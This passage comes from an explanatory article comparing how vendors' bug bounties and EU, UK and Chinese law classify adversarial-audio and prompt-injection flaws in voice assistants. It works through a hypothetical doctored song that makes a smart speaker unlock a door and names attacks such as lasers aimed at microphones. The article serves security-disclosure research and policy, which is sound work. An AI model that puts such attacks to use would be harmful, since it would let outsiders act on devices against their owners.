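Microsoft employees published advice on rating AI flaws in 2019 (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues). Microsoft (2023) later introduced a severity classification for AI systems, meant to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing reports.

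In the version from November 2024, Microsoft includes "input perturbation", which it defines as altering valid input so that a model produces incorrect output. Its example is an image, but the definition also fits adversarial audio. There are three possible outcomes:

- The flaw is critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf without the user doing anything.
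- It is important, one level lower, if the user has to do something, such as click a link.
- If the attacker can only influence the output, it is a content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI.

Prompt injection has the same three outcomes. A doctored recording that makes a transcription service write the wrong words would therefore be a content issue, even if it worked every time.

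Microsoft rated the EvilHarmony report "low", which is not one of the three outcomes. Its analysts may have lowered the rating because they also consider how easy an attack is to carry out, or they may have used another scale. Either way, a researcher could not have predicted the rating from the published text.

### Amazon's exclusions

Amazon's programme for devices covers Echo speakers, the Alexa app and several Alexa websites. In the version of 25 November 2025, Amazon rates prompt injection from medium to critical, depending on context, and gives the same range for attacks that perform unauthorised actions on behalf of users. The programme excludes model hallucinations, physical attacks and flaws in other companies' products.

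Amazon does not define these exclusions, and the first two, hallucinations and physical attacks, could cover adversarial audio. An analyst could reasonably describe a speech recogniser's transcript of words nobody said as a hallucination. "Physical attack" usually means opening a device or tampering with its circuits, but someone might also apply the term to aiming a laser at a microphone.

Amazon's severity scale for device flaws may help explain why it rated *Alexa Versus Alexa* "Medium". On that scale, a medium flaw can have an impact similar to that of a high one but require another flaw or some action by the user. The remote version of the attack required the victim to open a skill. But the published scale dates from four years after Amazon received the report, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

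Amazon also has a private bounty for its Nova models, which help power Alexa. It pays invited researchers $200 to $25,000 for findings that include prompt injections and jailbreaks "with security impact". When Amazon announced it, the company's public programme had paid a little over $55,000 for just over 30 confirmed findings in AI applications, or about $1,800 each. Google paid over $400,000 at an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Researchers filed more than 70 reports there, so the average was over $5,000 per report.

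Amazon's transcription service belongs to AWS, which has its own disclosure programme that excludes attacks needing physical access (AWS). The Stack quotes conditions that apparently determine when a flaw in an Amazon product, including the Echo, gets a CVE identifier. The flaw must score at least 4.0, and customers must have to act on it or assess its effects, unless it is likely to become public anyway. The requirement about customers would often rule out an identifier for flaws that Amazon fixes on its own servers.

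### Other vendors

The Russian company Yandex sells speakers with its own assistant, Alice. Its June 2025 rules, *Smart devices with Alice*, exclude "bypassing parental control by changing the voice" from payment. Yandex probably regards the bypass as a known limitation, since no speaker can reliably tell a child from an adult who sounds like one.

Tencent, whose transcription service was among EvilHarmony's targets, promises that an employee will follow up on every report. It condemns researchers who withhold technical details and may pay extra to those who help reproduce a flaw.

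In October 2025, Apple raised its top bug-bounty reward to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to those in commercial spyware. It has a separate category for wireless attacks from nearby. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of prompts and answers unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of its services.

The table compares the rules most relevant to voice products. A dash means that the rules, or published accounts of them, do not address the point.

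| Rules | Date | Misheard audio | Prompt injection | Imitated voice | Attacker nearby | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, devices | March 2025 | – | – | Probably excluded for lock screens | Counts as remote | $1 million, later $1.5 million |
| Google, abuse | March 2025 | Needs a realistic path to harm | Needs an effect on the victim | Probably covered | May lower the reward | $13,337 |
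| Google, AI | October 2025 | Probably depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | – | – | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, severity scale | November 2024 | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | – | – | Sets no rewards |
| Amazon, devices | November 2025 | Unclear | Medium to critical | – | "Physical attacks" excluded | – |
| Yandex, speakers | June 2025 | – | – | Excluded for parental controls | Data leaks must work without physical contact | $11,111 |

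### A song that opens a door

Suppose a researcher alters a song so that a smart speaker detects a command to unlock the front door. She tests it at home on her own account and her own lock, which does not require a PIN. The door unlocks in 12 of 20 attempts, and her friends hear only music.

Google's device programme would probably pass the report on if the recogniser runs on a server. The AI programme is a better fit because the attack does what Google's example describes, though with a doctored song instead of an injected prompt. The reward would depend partly on the product. The Gemini app is a flagship, but SecurityWeek does not mention Google Home in any of the three product tiers, so the maximum for Google Home might be below $20,000.

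How Amazon handles a report depends heavily on how the researcher describes the flaw. If she writes that Alexa hallucinates commands when it hears music, an analyst may close the report without considering that a command could unlock a door. The same flaw falls into a category rated from medium to critical if she writes that an outsider can perform unauthorised actions on behalf of the owner. She should also explain that the fault lies in Alexa and not in the lock, because Amazon excludes other companies' products.

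If the song only makes the speaker skip to the next track, the recogniser makes the same kind of mistake, but Google would probably treat it as a content issue. Amazon closes reports about a model's output as "informative" if they show no clear effect on security. If the lock required a PIN, the door would stay shut, and the report could be treated the same way.

The type of flaw still matters when the harm is serious. A burglar might unlock a door by playing an ordinary recording of "unlock the front door" through the letterbox. The assistant would have recognised the command correctly, so both vendors could reply that it works as intended, unless it was supposed to check whose voice it was. The researcher therefore has to show both that the door opened and that the assistant should have rejected the command.

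### Should bounties pay for model errors?

Google gives mostly practical reasons for excluding content issues from its bug bounty. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that the feedback button records details Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model, such as the model version and the user's context. A bounty report may not include these details.

Bounties also work best when each report leads to a separate fix. Google counts two device reports as duplicates if the same fix would solve both. This rule is easy to apply to a missing password check. But a researcher with a method like EvilHarmony's could produce thousands of altered songs, and there may be no fix that stops them all. To avoid paying repeatedly for one weakness, the vendor would have to decide when a new song shows a new weakness.

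Excluding these reports also has drawbacks. A feedback button is meant for users who get a bad answer, and it works poorly for a researcher who has spent months on an attack and wants to agree on a publication date. If the vendor refuses such reports, some researchers will publish without warning the vendor, and others will work on something that pays better.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often involve probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. These difficulties are a good reason to have different rules for AI flaws, rather than no rules.

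Vendors would also need a better way to rank the reports they accept. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, examined 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. CVSS and three other rating systems gave the different types of attack very similar scores, which are little help to an analyst deciding what to fix first.

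Basing bounties on harm seems right for a finished assistant. It filters out thousands of trivial errors, and a researcher can use a speaker and a smart lock to show whether an attack matters. It works less well for transcription services and models sold to developers, because the harm occurs in a customer's software. The researcher would have to build an application to demonstrate the harm, and the vendor could then blame the application rather than its own product. Microsoft made much the same distinction in its response to the AudioHijack report.

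A vendor could close this gap by publishing a sample application, such as a meeting summariser that can send email, and paying for attacks that work on it. It could also pay once for each new method, rather than for every song that uses it, and require a minimum success rate over a stated number of attempts. Researchers would then know in advance what they had to prove.

### What researchers may test and publish

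Testing a voice assistant can break its terms of service or a criminal law, so vendors often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Amazon promises to treat research that follows its rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the research, and promises not to sue researchers under US copyright law for getting around technical protections.

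Amazon cannot give permission on behalf of other companies, even if their technology is part of an Amazon product. This complicates testing of Alexa+, which uses Anthropic's Claude for some requests and may control another manufacturer's lock. Its waiver is also limited to research under the devices programme, so it might not have helped researchers who wanted to test Amazon's speaker recognition service for call centres.

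Amazon's restrictions on publication are a bigger problem. The company forbids researchers to disclose a reported flaw without its written consent, and its policy sets no date after which they may publish without it. Because the safe harbour depends on following the policy, a researcher who published after hearing nothing from Amazon for a year might lose both the legal protection and the reward. Amazon did agree to the publication of *Alexa Versus Alexa* before it had fixed the flaws the paper describes.

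Google asks for reasonable advance notice and welcomes publication after a fix. If a researcher takes a reward and then publishes without giving Google a reasonable deadline, Google may refuse to pay that person in future. These terms suit adversarial audio better, because nobody knows when or whether the vendor will fix the model.

Google's device and abuse rules also require that testing not break any law or disrupt anyone else's data. For abuse reports, researchers may target only their own accounts. A researcher can therefore play a doctored song to a speaker at home, but should not upload it to a video site to test whether it turns off other people's lights.

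A vendor's safe harbour does not bind prosecutors. Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a later administration can change this policy. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 contains no general defence for such research, which makes the vendor's permission more important there.

### Duties in law

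Three sets of rules deal directly with security reports about products such as smart speakers:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities; later, also fix vulnerabilities and have a disclosure policy |
| UK rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | 29 April 2024 | Publish a contact for reports and the period of security updates; no universal default passwords |
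| China's Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products | 1 September 2021 | Report vulnerabilities to the government within two days; fix them promptly |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most demanding of the three for vendors of voice assistants. It lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as important products. From December 2027, manufacturers of these products may assess their own compliance only if they follow recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

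The reporting duty already applies, including to products on sale before the Act. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

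### Is mishearing a vulnerability in the EU?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" fits a recogniser that picks up commands from a doctored song, even if its code has no bugs. The Act also covers the manufacturer's own servers if the product needs them to work, so running the recogniser in the cloud does not exempt it. This does not extend to a transcription service sold on its own, because it is not part of such a product.

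However, a research paper would not trigger the reporting duty, which applies only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. Researchers who attack their own speakers are not malicious, and real victims may well mistake an attack for a malfunction. Vendors may therefore have little to report about adversarial audio, even if attackers are using it.

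The duties that start in December 2027 could matter more, because manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. An attack that needs 61 loudspeakers and a clear path to the target might not qualify, but a song that works in ordinary living rooms probably would.

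The requirement depends on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks, so it is unlikely to ban the sale of a speaker whose recogniser nobody knows how to repair, although a strict reading could. A vendor could argue that an altered song does little damage if the speaker requires confirmation on the owner's phone before it unlocks a door. The Act might then lead vendors to improve the checks around the model without requiring them to improve the model itself.

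### Britain and China

This question does not arise under the British rules, because they cover "security issues" rather than vulnerabilities. A manufacturer must explain how people can report such issues, when it will acknowledge a report, and when it will send updates until the issue is resolved. A researcher with a doctored song can reasonably claim to have found a security issue with a smart speaker. But the rules do not require the manufacturer to fix the recogniser or to agree that anything is wrong with it, so they would mainly help a researcher whose report went unanswered.

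China's rules do not clearly define what counts as a vulnerability, and the answer has greater consequences for researchers there. In general, nobody may publish details of a vulnerability before the vendor has provided a remedy. Anyone who considers earlier publication necessary must assess it with the vendor and inform the authorities. The rules also prohibit giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. A researcher in Beijing can therefore report a flaw in Google Assistant to Google, but cannot share the details with a colleague in California before they are published.

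These rules suit bugs that a vendor can fix in a few weeks. If adversarial audio counts as a vulnerability, a researcher might have to wait indefinitely for a fix, or negotiate with every vendor whose product the attack affects. Researchers at Chinese institutions have still published such attacks, including some for which no vendor had announced a fix. They may have had the vendors' agreement, or they and the authorities may regard the work as research on a general weakness of speech recognition rather than disclosure of a particular vulnerability.
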